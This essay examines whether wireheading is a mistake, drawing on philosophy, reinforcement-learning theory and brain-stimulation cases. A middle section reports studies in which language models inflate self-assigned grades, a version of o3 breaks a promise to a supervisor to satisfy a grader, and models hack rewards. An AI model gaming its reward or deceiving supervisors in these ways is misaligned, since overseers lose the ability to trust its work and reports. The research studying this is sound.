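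Hibbard thinks he is an agent that would stay out. In the 2012 paper he mentions that his dogs are out of sight and that, because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their happiness and judges it from his mental model of the house, not from what he can see, so he has a reason to avoid any delusion that would spoil the model. He can still watch a film, which only updates his model of a make-believe world. This is plausible for someone who cares about his dogs, but it doesn't help a person who looks inside himself and finds only predictions of reward.

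### When an agent is unsure what it values

muflax might say that he doesn't know his own values well enough to use the rule. Everitt and Hutter have an example of this too. A chess agent has to learn its true utility function from rewards. It starts out two-thirds confident that losing is worth −1 and one-third confident that losing is worth 1, and it knows that a neutral position is worth 0. If it loses on purpose and fixes its sensor to report a reward of 1, the evidence will tell it that losing was good all along. It expects to score 1 by doing this, against 0 for the neutral position, so it loses on purpose.

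The proposed remedy is to forbid any action that would shift, on average, the agent's beliefs about its values. Someone should become more confident that there is milk in the fridge after seeing it there, but not after merely deciding to look. Using the rigged sensor is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. Under this restriction, the agent has to judge losing by the odds it started with, which give an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. This is worse than 0, so the agent no longer wants to lose.

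This is a useful warning to muflax, who learns what he wants from what turns out to be rewarding. If the electrode makes everything feel rewarding, the bliss that follows is poor evidence that he wanted bliss. But the remedy is only to rely on his present best guess about what he wants, which may already be the electrode.

### The same rule with different weights

Suppose an ordinary year contains 5 units of pleasure and 6 units of worldly good, meaning whatever a person values outside his own head, such as his friends' welfare or the truth of his beliefs. A wireheaded year contains 10 units of pleasure and no worldly good. The person gives weight a to pleasure and 1−a to worldly good, where a is between 0 and 1. By his current values, the ordinary year is worth 5a + 6(1−a), or 6−a, and the wireheaded year is worth 10a.

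| Weight on pleasure | Ordinary year | Wireheaded year | Choice by current values |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.3 | 5.7 | 3 | refuse |
| a = 6/11 | 5.45 | 5.45 | indifferent |
| a = 1 | 5 | 10 | accept |

The person with a = 0.3 refuses and the person with a = 1 accepts, though they agree about all the facts and apply the same rule correctly. muflax, who found the two prospects about equally nice, would have a weight near 6/11. If he is unsure of his weight and thinks 0.3 and 1 equally likely, the ordinary year is worth 5.35 to him on average and the wireheaded year 6.5, so he accepts.

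Now suppose that a person scores the wireheaded year by the values he would have afterwards, and that the procedure would make him rate any year at 10. The ordinary year is worth at most 6, so he accepts whatever a is. The same reasoning would also support an operation that gave him a year of toothache and made him rate it at 10. Someone who cares only about pleasure should reject that operation because it is horrible by his current values. So muflax has as much reason as Hibbard to judge by current values. If he gives all his weight to pleasure, he will then refuse the toothache and accept the electrode.

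Under this rule, even the objector might accept the electrode. With a = 0.3 he refuses 10 units of pleasure, but he would accept anything above 19, because 0.3 × 19 is 5.7. To refuse any amount of pleasure, he has to deny that enough of it can make up for losing everything else. He may well deny this, but then he is relying on another value that muflax may not share.

The rule can also be used against the objector. Imagine a pill that would lower a person's weight on pleasure from 1 to 0.3. After taking it, he would refuse the electrode and live an ordinary year, worth 5 by his current values. Without the pill, he would take the electrode and get 10, so he refuses the pill. A participant in the debate over goal preservation observed that a pure egoist may want to avoid becoming more altruistic, and Southan agreed.

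Judging wireheading by current values can therefore make a person averse to it if he already cares about things it would take away. It can't create an aversion that his values don't already support. To use this argument against muflax, an objector would have to show that muflax gives pleasure less weight than muflax thinks.

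## Is the person who does not object mistaken about what moves him?

muflax has a reason for giving pleasure so much weight. When he looks inside himself he finds predictions about which actions will bring reward, and corrections when the predictions fail, and nothing else that he would call valuing. Someone who believes this about himself can argue that he has only ever pursued enjoyable feelings, so an electrode that supplied them reliably would cost him nothing he cares about.

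This argument starts from psychological hedonism, the claim that people pursue only pleasure. That claim could be true without hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and the reverse is also possible. Psychological hedonism is about what motivates people, so an objector can dispute it with evidence that muflax could accept without feeling any aversion to wireheading.

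### The stamp collector

Psychological hedonism is hard to refute if its defenders can assume a pleasure wherever they need one. If a man gives money to charity, they can say he must have enjoyed giving it more than he would have enjoyed spending it. They can also say that a mother who jumps in front of a car to save her child must have got a burst of pleasure from choosing to do it, and that this pleasure outweighed everything she stood to lose.

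The AI researcher Nate Soares mocks this reasoning in a parable about a robot that trades trinkets and always ends up with as many stamps as it can get. Some philosophers call it a stamp collector, until they learn that it has only a few sensors and a model of the world in its memory. They decide that it can't be after real stamps, since it has no direct access to them, and must be maximising a stamp counter in its head. Then someone finds a way to change the counter and offers the robot either one stamp, or no stamp and ten added to the counter. The robot takes the stamp. The philosophers conclude that refusing must have been worth more than ten units of "stampyness". When the robot also turns down the counter's highest setting, they postulate a second, hidden counter.

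Soares points out that the program has no better access to its counter than to its stamps. Both are physical things that its actions can change, and it could use its model to predict changes in either. The simple explanation of its behavior is that it predicts how many stamps each action would bring and picks the one that would bring the most. In the same way, a person's thoughts can be about things outside his head even though they all occur inside it.

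Soares's robot story is a good answer to anyone who thinks that psychological hedonism has to be true, but it doesn't show that hedonism is false of muflax. Soares agrees that someone could build a robot that maximises its counter, and says we can find out which kind of robot we have by offering it the counter. His robot refuses because he wrote the story that way, but muflax doesn't refuse when people offer him the equivalent.

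### Wanting things that bring no pleasure

In June 2011, the same month as muflax's challenge, Luke Muehlhauser posted *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* on LessWrong. It gives the two-step argument he used with people who told him that the desire for pleasure motivates all human action.

Muehlhauser first asks people to imagine that scientists could connect them to a machine that gives maximal pleasure for the rest of an abnormally long life, then launch them into deep space at nearly the speed of light, where nobody could ever interfere. Most people say no because they realise that they also want other things, such as to visit Costa Rica and help their loved ones succeed. Muehlhauser admits that people can misjudge their desires when they rely on such intuitions, so he then turns to neuroscience.

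This step relies on evidence that dopamine drives wanting but not liking. In one experiment Muehlhauser cites, researchers gave rats intensely salty doses when the rats were short of salt for the first time in their lives. The rats had never found so much salt pleasant, yet the neural signs of wanting appeared at once. Muehlhauser suggests that we confuse wanting with liking partly because single neurons in a brain region called the ventral pallidum carry both signals.

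The first step doesn't work on muflax, since he isn't one of the people who say no. (One of Muehlhauser's commenters wasn't either, and said that he would get into the machine for the wireheading.)

The second step is more useful, but it proves less than Muehlhauser wants. Some of his cases are compatible with pursuing pleasure and misjudging what will bring it. As a commenter remarked, a child may want to put his hand in the fire and not like the result. A smoker who hates smoking and lights up anyway is a better counterexample, because he correctly expects no pleasure. His case shows that psychological hedonism is false if it covers everything that drives people. But muflax could agree and add that he would be glad to lose a craving for something he doesn't enjoy. To give muflax a reason to hesitate, an objector needs an example of something he would want to go on wanting, such as his friends'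 welfare. Separate circuits for wanting and liking make such a desire possible, but they don't show that muflax has one.

### What reward does to a learner

muflax's own evidence is weaker than he thinks. Suppose he wants to see a film, it bores him, and he stops wanting to see films like it. This is what would happen if he had wanted the film for the pleasure. But it is also what would happen if pleasure merely trained his wants, without being what they were for.

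Alex Turner makes this distinction for learning systems in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably makes choices like taking reward without pizza over pizza without reward. He argues that training an agent with reward doesn't generally make it a reward optimiser.

In his example, you go for pizza with friends after work and take a bite. The taste triggers reward in your brain, here meaning a signal that strengthens whatever led to it. The thoughts that led to the bite were mostly about the world: the shop is nearby, seeing your friends will be fun, the slice is in front of you. The signal makes those thoughts more likely to guide you next time. If you had instead been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the signal would have strengthened that thought, and you would have moved a little closer to caring about reward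 for its own sake.

The arithmetic of a simple training method, REINFORCE, makes the same point. After each action, it changes the adjustable numbers θ inside the agent by

Δθ = η (R − b) ∇ log π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and ∇ gives the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. R is the reward, b is roughly the reward the agent has been getting lately, and η is a small step size. If b is 0.2, a reward of 1 makes the action more likely and a reward of 0 makes it less likely. R determines the size and sign of the change, but the formula doesn't require the agent to have any idea of R.

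Turner applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen its habits of spotting and grabbing rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no obvious motive to seize it, because its training never strengthened any thoughts about the button. Turner argues that even if training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, those agents need not care about reward. Evolution selected for creatures that spread their genes, but it produced people, who mostly care about other things. Similarly, if the bin stands in a blue room, training also selects for agents that end up near blue walls, but that is no reason to expect the robot to value blue walls.

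Some theorems show that certain learning methods eventually arrive at the most rewarding behaviour possible. Turner observes that if these theorems applied to people, anyone would eventually cross the world to take cocaine, because the drug's high reward would raise his estimate of the value of each step towards it, however far away he started. The theorems apply only to a learner who tries everything, which no sensible person does.

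In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx goes further and treats reward as evidence about what is valuable. Someone who wants a donut can want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without having tasted it. On this model, disappointment with a film is evidence that it wasn't worth seeing, and muflax's corrections no longer suggest that he wanted the feeling.

None of this proves muflax wrong about himself. Turner concedes in a footnote that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signals, and he doesn't think they are the same. He also thinks that most people, if they weren't very hungry, would choose "pleasure but no pizza" over pizza without the pleasure. So even on his view, people often eat for the pleasure.

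### Byrnes's demon

Turner limited his argument to training methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a separate model of the world for planning. People do plan, so Steven Byrnes's account in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* is closer to muflax's case. Byrnes thinks the human brain is roughly a learner of the following kind.

1. It builds a model of the world from experience, and can predict that a dropped ball will bounce.
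2. It also learns to predict reward. It can't look up the reward for an imaginary situation, so it has to try things and see, like someone who expects to dislike a film the second time and finds that he enjoys it even more.
3. It takes the actions that its models predict will lead to high reward.

Byrnes argues that the third step isn't psychological hedonism, although it sounds just like it. He describes the same machine as two characters, a planner called DEDRA who starts with no desires and a little demon who can edit her desires. The demon compares the actual reward with how much she desired what has just happened. If she gave it 10 points and the reward was −5, he lowers her desire for it. He doesn't understand the world, so he uses crude rules, such as adjusting the appeal of whatever she is thinking about at the time.

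Together, DEDRA and the demon form a system that maximises reward. But DEDRA does the planning, and she plans to get candy, friendship, or whatever else the demon has made attractive. She could come to desire reward itself only if she had a concept of it and the demon assigned some credit to that concept.

Byrnes gives two reasons why this may not happen. The first is timing. If credit goes mainly to things that come slightly before the reward, the reward signal itself is a poor candidate for it. He calls the second reason "Finders Keepers". Suppose a child learns that candy brings 10 points of reward, and comes to desire it to that degree. Years later, she learns that certain signals in her brain accompany the candy and predict the same 10 points. Her prediction was already right, so the difference between actual and predicted reward is 10 − 10 = 0. With no error to correct, she learns about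 the signals without coming to desire them.

In a later exchange, a sceptic thought this sort of account was fragile. A very dim agent would enjoy watching videos of its reward button, a brighter one would care about the actual button, and one a little brighter still would notice the wire from the button to its own reward circuit. The reply was that noticing the wire isn't enough, because the agent uses its current desires to judge the plan of short-circuiting it, and people don't get hooked on a drug by understanding how it works.

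Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is wanting more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, which is caring about nothing else. If we equate the drive with hedonism, he thinks almost everyone has only the weak one. He isn't sure we should equate them, because feelings of pleasure have a complicated relation to the brain's reward signal. If this plausible theory is right, muflax probably cares about more than reward. We can't be more certain than that, because the demon edits each person's desires according to what that person was thinking about. A man who has spent years thinking about his own rewards is therefore more likely than most to be an exception.

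### Agents that do seek reward

Some planners pursue reward because their designers built them to. One is Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, which used the delusion box. Another is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world it might be in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner concedes that AIXI would wirehead forever, but doubts that real trained systems approach AIXI.

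A neuroscientist who had worked on dopamine argued in an online debate that people are more like these agents than Turner allows. In his view, people make important decisions by imagining the outcomes and estimating, badly, how rewarding each would be. Someone considering Nozick's machine imagines his family's grief so vividly that it outweighs a lifetime of bliss in his rough estimate. A more capable person would weigh the two correctly and be more likely to enter the machine.

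Another participant replied that very intelligent people do the opposite when reward conflicts with what they hold most dear. He also thought that a serious hedonist has to give up much pleasure now for the sake of the person he will be in thirty years. Anyone who can do that can organise his life around a goal other than his present feelings, which leaves open whether that goal has to be pleasure.

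If the neuroscientist's theory is right, people should change their minds once someone corrects their estimate. But Yudkowsky refused the pill even while granting that it might be more fun than science, so it is hard to see what he miscalculated.

muflax might also be wrong in a different direction. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that people choose goals partly by how much better than expected they will turn out. In the simplest version, a goal's appeal is U = V − V̂, where V is the future reward it will actually bring and V̂ is the person's current estimate of it. A goal with V = 10 and V̂ = 4 has an appeal of 6. Once he has learned to expect all 10, its appeal is 0. This explains why nobody who has solved a maze stands at the exit reliving the victory.

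Gershman asks what would stop an agent that can choose its own goals from making everything rewarding and entering "perpetual bliss". In his model, bliss that the agent fully expects has no appeal. If muflax works like this, he is mistaken in thinking that a steady supply of reward is what moves him. However, Gershman also considers a version in which reward keeps some appeal of its own, and suggests that people may differ in how much. The model fits some findings about people, such as that their moment-to-moment happiness in a gambling task depends heavily on recent surprises, but we can't tell from it how much appeal reward itself has for muflax.

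### Models that grade themselves

Several experiments have looked for wireheading in language models. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) used REINFORCE to train two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. An external score measured accuracy, which for summaries meant their overlap with a reference summary.

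There were three conditions, and the results on summarisation were as follows.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Source of the reward | Result on summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score | Reward and accuracy both about 0.20 |
| Honest | Yes | External score | Self-grade about 0.55 above accuracy |
| Self-graded | Yes | Its own grade | Reward about 0.95, accuracy about 0.05 |

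The honest and self-graded conditions use the same prompts and differ only in whether the grade counts. The models were overconfident even when it didn't, but making it count raised inflation on summaries from about 0.55 to about 0.92. Self-graded inflation was only about 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and cheat at the same time.

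Africa and Ting had predicted the inflation with a short proof. It assumes that manipulation is always available and always brings the maximum reward of 1, while honest work brings at most r, which is less than 1. An agent that chooses honest work for one step then loses at least 1 − r in reward, however well it acts afterwards. With r = 0.2, the loss is at least 0.8.

The proof shows which behaviour gets the most reward, and the experiment shows that training can find it. Neither shows that the models wanted reward. When a model happens to write a high grade, R is high, and the REINFORCE formula makes high grades more likely. After enough rounds it writes high grades all the time. This would happen whether the model had no concept of reward or schemed to get it. On Turner's purely behavioural definition, the self-graded model might count as a reward optimiser within this one task. But to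 find out whether it pursues reward or has just acquired a habit of writing high numbers, we would have to change what it believes about how to get reward and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Do trained models pursue reward itself?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did roughly this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the company's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The documents described what the grader rewards and what leadership wants, but never showed a model acting on either.

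In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and can then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The researchers also tested harmless style choices in code, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader. How the model resolved conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

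This is better evidence of reward-seeking than the self-grading experiment, because the two copies started with the same habits and acquired different beliefs. It still doesn't show that o3 cared about reward for its own sake. As Højmark and colleagues say, their measure can't distinguish that from pleasing the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Their evidence that reward-seeking increases during reinforcement learning also comes from one run of one model family.

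Other recent results are mixed. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained models on small grid puzzles with a hidden measure of safe behaviour, and found that optimising for reward raised the visible score without improving the hidden one. As with the self-grading models, this could be habit. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned many ways to cheat but only a "light drive" to use them, and its behaviour elsewhere changed little.

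Turner returned to the subject in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He says that most so-called reward hacking consists of finding an unintended solution, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into the code, rather than seeking the reward signal for its own sake. In an earlier experiment that nudged Anthropic's Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Even so, Turner now thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. Unlike a child, who comes to love her friends long before she hears of the brain's reward system, a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning starts, so the training can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there.

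That difference is a reason not to apply the o3 result to muflax. But the experiments do show that some learners come to track whatever delivers their reward and others don't, so muflax can't conclude that he pursues only reward just because he learns from it.

### A test with two buttons

Since the general theories don't settle muflax's case, he has to examine his own choices. One contributor to the exchange about Byrnes's account imagined two buttons. Both make a rabbit disappear and give you a pill that erases the memory, but the second makes the rabbit disappear painfully. You will feel the same afterwards whichever you press, so if you prefer the first, something other than your future feelings is moving you.

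A psychological hedonist can answer that the thought of the rabbit's pain is unpleasant now, and that you press the first button to get rid of the unpleasantness. One of Muehlhauser's commenters quotes the philosopher G. E. Moore's reply that a desire for an object may contain some pleasure in the thought of it and still be a desire for the object. This seems right. The thought upsets you because you don't want the rabbit to suffer. If you only wanted to stop being upset, a pill that made you forget the rabbit before you chose would work just as well.

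If muflax cares which button he presses, then he was mistaken about what moves him, and he can no longer argue that he would lose nothing by wireheading. But the loss may be too small to change his choice. Suppose he finds that he gives pleasure a weight of 0.9 instead of 1. With the illustrative figures, an ordinary year is then worth 6 − 0.9 = 5.1 to him and a wireheaded year 9, so he still takes the electrode.

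He could also accept all of the psychology and still be a hedonist. One commenter complained that Muehlhauser was attacking an argument that few defenders of pleasure make, since they can admit that people desire other things but deny that those things are good. Another agreed that people care about more than pleasure but asked whether they should. He wondered why he should want something that didn't make him happy just because his genes had wired him to, and whether he ought to rewire himself completely as a hedonist. If this commenter cares about his friends for their own sake, he has a reason not to, because the rewiring would be a loss by his present values.

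But someone might understand all of this, think about the rabbit, and still not mind which button he pressed. He is not mistaken about his motives when he says he cares only about how he feels.

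## Can trying it show that someone was wrong to refuse?

People who refuse wireheading may be wrong about themselves too. Defenders often tell them that they would approve of the procedure once they had it, so their refusal must be a mistake. People also argue this way about ordinary choices, as the philosopher Elizabeth Harman discusses in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009).

An extreme version appeared in denisbider's *Welcome to Heaven*, posted on LessWrong in January 2010. denisbider imagined a benevolent AI that would keep everyone in bliss for as long as the universe lasted. Anyone who disliked the prospect wouldn't feel bad for long, because the AI could change their preferences until they wanted it.

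### Approval that comes with the procedure

Another contributor, Kaj Sotala, responded with *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, arguing that whether a wirehead approves depends on how the surgeon does the wiring. The brain handles wanting and liking separately, so the surgeon could make someone want nothing but the bliss, feel indifferent to whether it continued, or enjoy every minute while wishing it would stop.

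Sotala's test case is "anti-wireheading". Surgeons rewire a man so that he is in excruciating pain and compulsively tries to get the pain back if it ever stops. He now wants something he didn't want before the operation. By the defender's reasoning, he has discovered that he was wrong to refuse, but hardly anyone would say so.

A person's approval after the procedure can be evidence that he was wrong to refuse it only if the procedure leaves him free to disapprove. Let H be the claim that he was wrong to refuse, and A the fact that he approves afterwards. Learning A multiplies the odds of H by P(A|H)/P(A|not H). If the procedure guarantees approval, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. If approval had a probability of 0.8 when he was wrong to refuse and 0.4 when he wasn't, it would double the odds.

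A defender of wireheading can reply that the anti-wirehead is in agony and the wirehead is in bliss. This difference is real, but it means the reason to wirehead is the bliss. The approval adds nothing, and the person who refused already knew about the bliss.

Sotala drew a much stronger conclusion, that no argument can show people to be wrong about what they want. Several readers objected. One pointed out that if someone wants a thing on Monday and its opposite on Tuesday, it's still true that he wanted the first thing on Monday. But he could still have been mistaken on Monday about some of his own desires. Sotala granted that people can be wrong about their wants in a broader sense than he had intended. The rabbit test could reveal such a mistake.

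### What Wei Dai actually asked

Sotala had attributed the argument about the contented wirehead to Wei Dai, another contributor to the site, but added a correction to the post after Wei Dai told him it wasn't his argument. Wei Dai had asked what a person would prefer if they knew what wireheading felt like, and had suggested that a benevolent AI might be able to work this out and tell them. He thought that people without this knowledge perhaps shouldn't be so sure of their refusal, but he wasn't proposing to wirehead anyone by force.

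This is an appeal to idealised preferences, the ones a person would have with better information and clearer thinking. Many philosophers who think that a life goes well when a person gets what he wants say that only informed wants count, because people often want things as a result of a mistake.

Anti-wireheading is no objection to Wei Dai's version. As he pointed out, if the AI asks whether you would choose agony knowing what it felt like, the answer is obviously no, even though you would choose it after the surgeons had changed you.

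Wei Dai asked Sotala to imagine choosing between two ice creams without knowing how either tastes. You pick the red one because you like red, but the AI predicts that you would choose the blue one if you knew the flavours. Wei Dai expected that you would then switch. Sotala agreed that he would, but said that his underlying preference, for the ice cream that tasted best, would not change. He would only have learned how to satisfy it. He compared this to choosing a home. People underestimate how much a long commute will affect their happiness and overestimate how much extra space will, and someone who learns this may choose a different house without changing what they want from one.

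Sotala then changed the example so that he wants the best ice cream he can get, provided it isn't blue. Hearing that the blue one tastes better now gives him no reason to switch. He thought refusing wireheading could be like this, if a person wants the most enjoyable life available, provided the enjoyment doesn't come from a wire.

A critic called such a preference neurotic. It does sound neurotic, but mostly because nobody cares about the colour of ice cream. Someone who wants the best chocolate that wasn't made by slaves will also disregard the fact that slave-made chocolate tastes better, and he isn't neurotic. We can't judge from taste alone whether a restriction is silly, so the critic would have to show that caring about the source of one's happiness is more like caring about the colour of ice cream than caring about slavery.

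He tried to show it with a series of small steps. The first is a slight improvement to your mind, which you would probably welcome. Once you have it, the next improvement looks desirable, and so on until you are just short of being a wirehead and can clearly see that wireheading is best. He concluded that the AI would be right to fix someone who refused, just as it would be right to fix a depressed patient.

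But each step changes the person who judges the next one. Suppose someone gives pleasure a weight of 0.3 and each step adds 0.1. With the illustrative figures used earlier, he accepts the electrode only above a weight of about 0.55. He still refuses after two steps, at 0.5, but accepts after the third, at 0.6. If he had foreseen all three, he would have refused the first, because by his original values a wireheaded year was much worse than an ordinary one. A surgeon who took enough steps could lead someone to anti-wireheading in the same way.

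### Sushi, beef and bliss

One reader thought Sotala's position couldn't explain an ordinary case. A man doesn't want to try sushi, a friend talks him into it, and he likes it so much that he eats it all the time. The story is the same if we replace "sushi" with "wireheading", yet most people would say he had been wrong about sushi and would hesitate to say the same about wireheading.

Another reader pointed out that the man refused sushi because he wrongly expected to dislike it, so trying it corrected his prediction. A person who refuses wireheading typically already expects to enjoy it immensely, and trying it would only confirm that.

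The first reader also imagined someone forcing a committed vegetarian to eat beef. The vegetarian likes it so much that he can't stop, and he is miserable about it. His new appetite doesn't show that he was wrong to avoid beef, since taste was never his reason for avoiding it.

So whether a trial can show that someone was wrong to refuse depends on his reason for refusing. If he thinks wireheading would feel hollow or leave him restless, he is like the man who wouldn't try sushi, and a trial could prove him wrong. A trial could equally prove muflax wrong, if he expects lasting contentment and the bliss soon bores him. But trying the electrode can't show whether someone was right to refuse out of concern for his children.

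Wei Dai also pointed out that someone can know wireheading would be the best feeling possible without knowing how good that feeling is. Sotala conceded that learning how good it is might sway some people. But he doubted that merely adding a memory of the bliss to someone's mind would change their preferences, because remembering happiness doesn't make people as happy as they were. It may make them wistful or bitter, or they may feel nothing. Sotala thought the memory would change what a person wanted only if it came with new emotional or motivational associations.

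This seems too strong, since remembering how good the sushi was is enough to make the man order it again. But it points to the difficulty with wireheading, where the memory might come with a craving.

### Eight ways a preference can change

Wei Dai listed the ways wants can change, borrowing most of the list from another contributor. He asked whether everyone could agree on which ways were acceptable. The examples in the last column of this table are only illustrations.

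| Kind of change | Wei Dai's verdict | What it could be in this debate |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what follows from one's beliefs | Acceptable | Noticing that one's objection also condemns hot baths |
| New evidence | Acceptable | Learning that the bliss never palls |
| Correcting an old miscalculation | Acceptable | Finding that one had overestimated what one would lose |
| Forgetting something | It depends | No longer remembering what one's work was like |
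| Making a new miscalculation | Unacceptable | Being too euphoric to add up the costs |
| Accidental physical change, such as brain damage | Unacceptable | A craving that nobody intended |
| Deliberate physical change | It depends | Surgery that removes other interests |
| Anything else | It depends | |

Wei Dai classified his own proposal as a case of new evidence. That is right if the AI only tells a person what he would prefer, or if it could somehow convey the feeling without changing anything else in his mind. Permanent wireheading gives him new evidence about how the bliss feels, but it also deliberately changes his brain and may damage it. When he then says that he approves, we can't tell whether the evidence, the deliberate change or the damage is responsible.

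Even the acceptable changes may not lead to a single answer. One reader noted that people can come to want different things depending on the order in which they learn things and the feelings they happen to attach to each. A man who learns how bliss feels and then reads about people with ruined lives may end up with different preferences from a man who learns the same facts in the reverse order. Another reader distrusted a long series of improvements for a similar reason. He wants to become a certain kind of man, but he wouldn't trust the opinions of whoever that man would want to become.

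One participant rejected the whole approach and said that rewiring his brain would be acceptable only if he gave informed consent beforehand. This is a sensible rule about what others may do to him, but it doesn't help him decide whether to consent.

### Experiences that nobody can imagine beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that through some experiences a person learns what something is like, which he couldn't have imagined beforehand, and also comes to care about different things. Becoming a parent is her best-known example. If she is right, someone can't decide whether to have a child in the usual way, by imagining both lives and picking the one he prefers, because he can't imagine life as a parent and becoming one may change his preferences.

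Perfect wireheading would presumably be transformative in both ways. This is a problem both for people who refuse because of how they imagine it and for muflax, who had no objection to what he imagined, because none of them has felt anything like it.

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that parenthood is so hard to imagine. She adds that even if it were, a woman could still decide rationally by relying on what others say about it. She considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they think about how glad they are that their children exist. A mother can reasonably be glad that her son exists even if she would have had a better life without children, so her gladness isn't good evidence that she chose well.

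A contented wirehead would be a worse witness than she is, since the procedure may have produced his contentment directly. A better witness would be someone who had felt the bliss, returned to normal, and still cared about other things. Nobody has come back from perfect wireheading, but doctors have met patients who briefly felt something like it.

### The patient who asked to be a little happier

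In 2012 the neurologist Matthis Synofzik, with Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, published "How Happy Is Too Happy?", an article prompted by a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. The science writer Lone Frank retells the case in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* (2018). Surgeons had put electrodes into the man's nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system, and the stimulation had relieved his symptoms quite well. When the battery needed changing a few years later, he went to a hospital in Tübingen, where Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate how he felt from 1 to 10.

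| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the patient smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts the ecstasy was almost out of control. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which left his happiness and anxiety at roughly normal levels.

The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up after all. He felt fine, but thought he needed to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall. The patient gave in and agreed to come back for checkups, but soon stopped coming.

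This man was much closer to Wei Dai's informed chooser than to Sotala's wirehead. He made his request at 3 volts, in a normal mood and remembering what 4 volts had been like, so it is better evidence than anything he could have said at 4 volts. He also seems to have kept some judgment about the experience, since he had found 5 volts too much and was now asking only for a little more.

This patient's case is still weak evidence against someone who refuses wireheading. The nucleus accumbens is involved in addiction as well as pleasure, so he may partly have been craving the stimulation. He had also been seriously ill for years, and he wanted somewhat better moods in an otherwise ordinary life. A healthy person could want that too and still refuse to give up everything else for bliss.

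The doctors didn't claim that he was mistaken about what he wanted. They wrote that they had no obligation to go beyond established therapeutic levels at a patient's request, and that patients don't decide how to calibrate a pacemaker either. Frank objects that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, while everyone is an expert on their own mood. Synofzik and his colleagues didn't think that using stimulation to make people happier was necessarily unethical, but they objected to the lack of evidence that it helps, the risk of severe harm and the cost.

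*Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 other patients, seven of whom had abnormally high mood and energy for about two days after a change in stimulation settings. Most of the seven enjoyed this and wished it had lasted longer, but two found it a bit "too much". Because people can disagree about induced euphoria after experiencing it, their opinions are more informative than approval that a procedure guarantees.

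Continuing to press the button is less informative than either. Nautilus also describes a 1986 case of an American woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She discovered that it gave her erotic pleasure and spent whole days stimulating herself. She lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Her family eventually pushed her to get help. Her behaviour shows how strongly she wanted the stimulation, but not whether, on reflection, she thought this was a good way to live.

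### Why neither self can be the judge

The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys once treated a young woman with brain stimulation. Her compulsions didn't improve, but she suddenly felt very happy and begged him to leave the settings as they were. He answered that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and turned the device off.

Ethicists disagree about how much such a request should count. Some require a patient to approve of a change in her personality before it happens. Others let her later judgment decide, provided that nobody forced or tricked her and that she knows and approves of how the change came about. The second rule has the problem that Sotala identified. Suppose a fully informed man agrees to anti-wireheading to win a bet, and the surgeons make him approve of both the pain and the operation. He meets every condition even though he is in agony.

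It might help to ask what a person wants to want. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen, 2017) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people act autonomously when the desires they act on are ones they want to have. An addict who wishes he didn't crave the drug fails this test, and so does a vegetarian who can't stop eating beef. A contented wirehead might pass it, but only because the surgeon could change both his desires and his desires about them at once.

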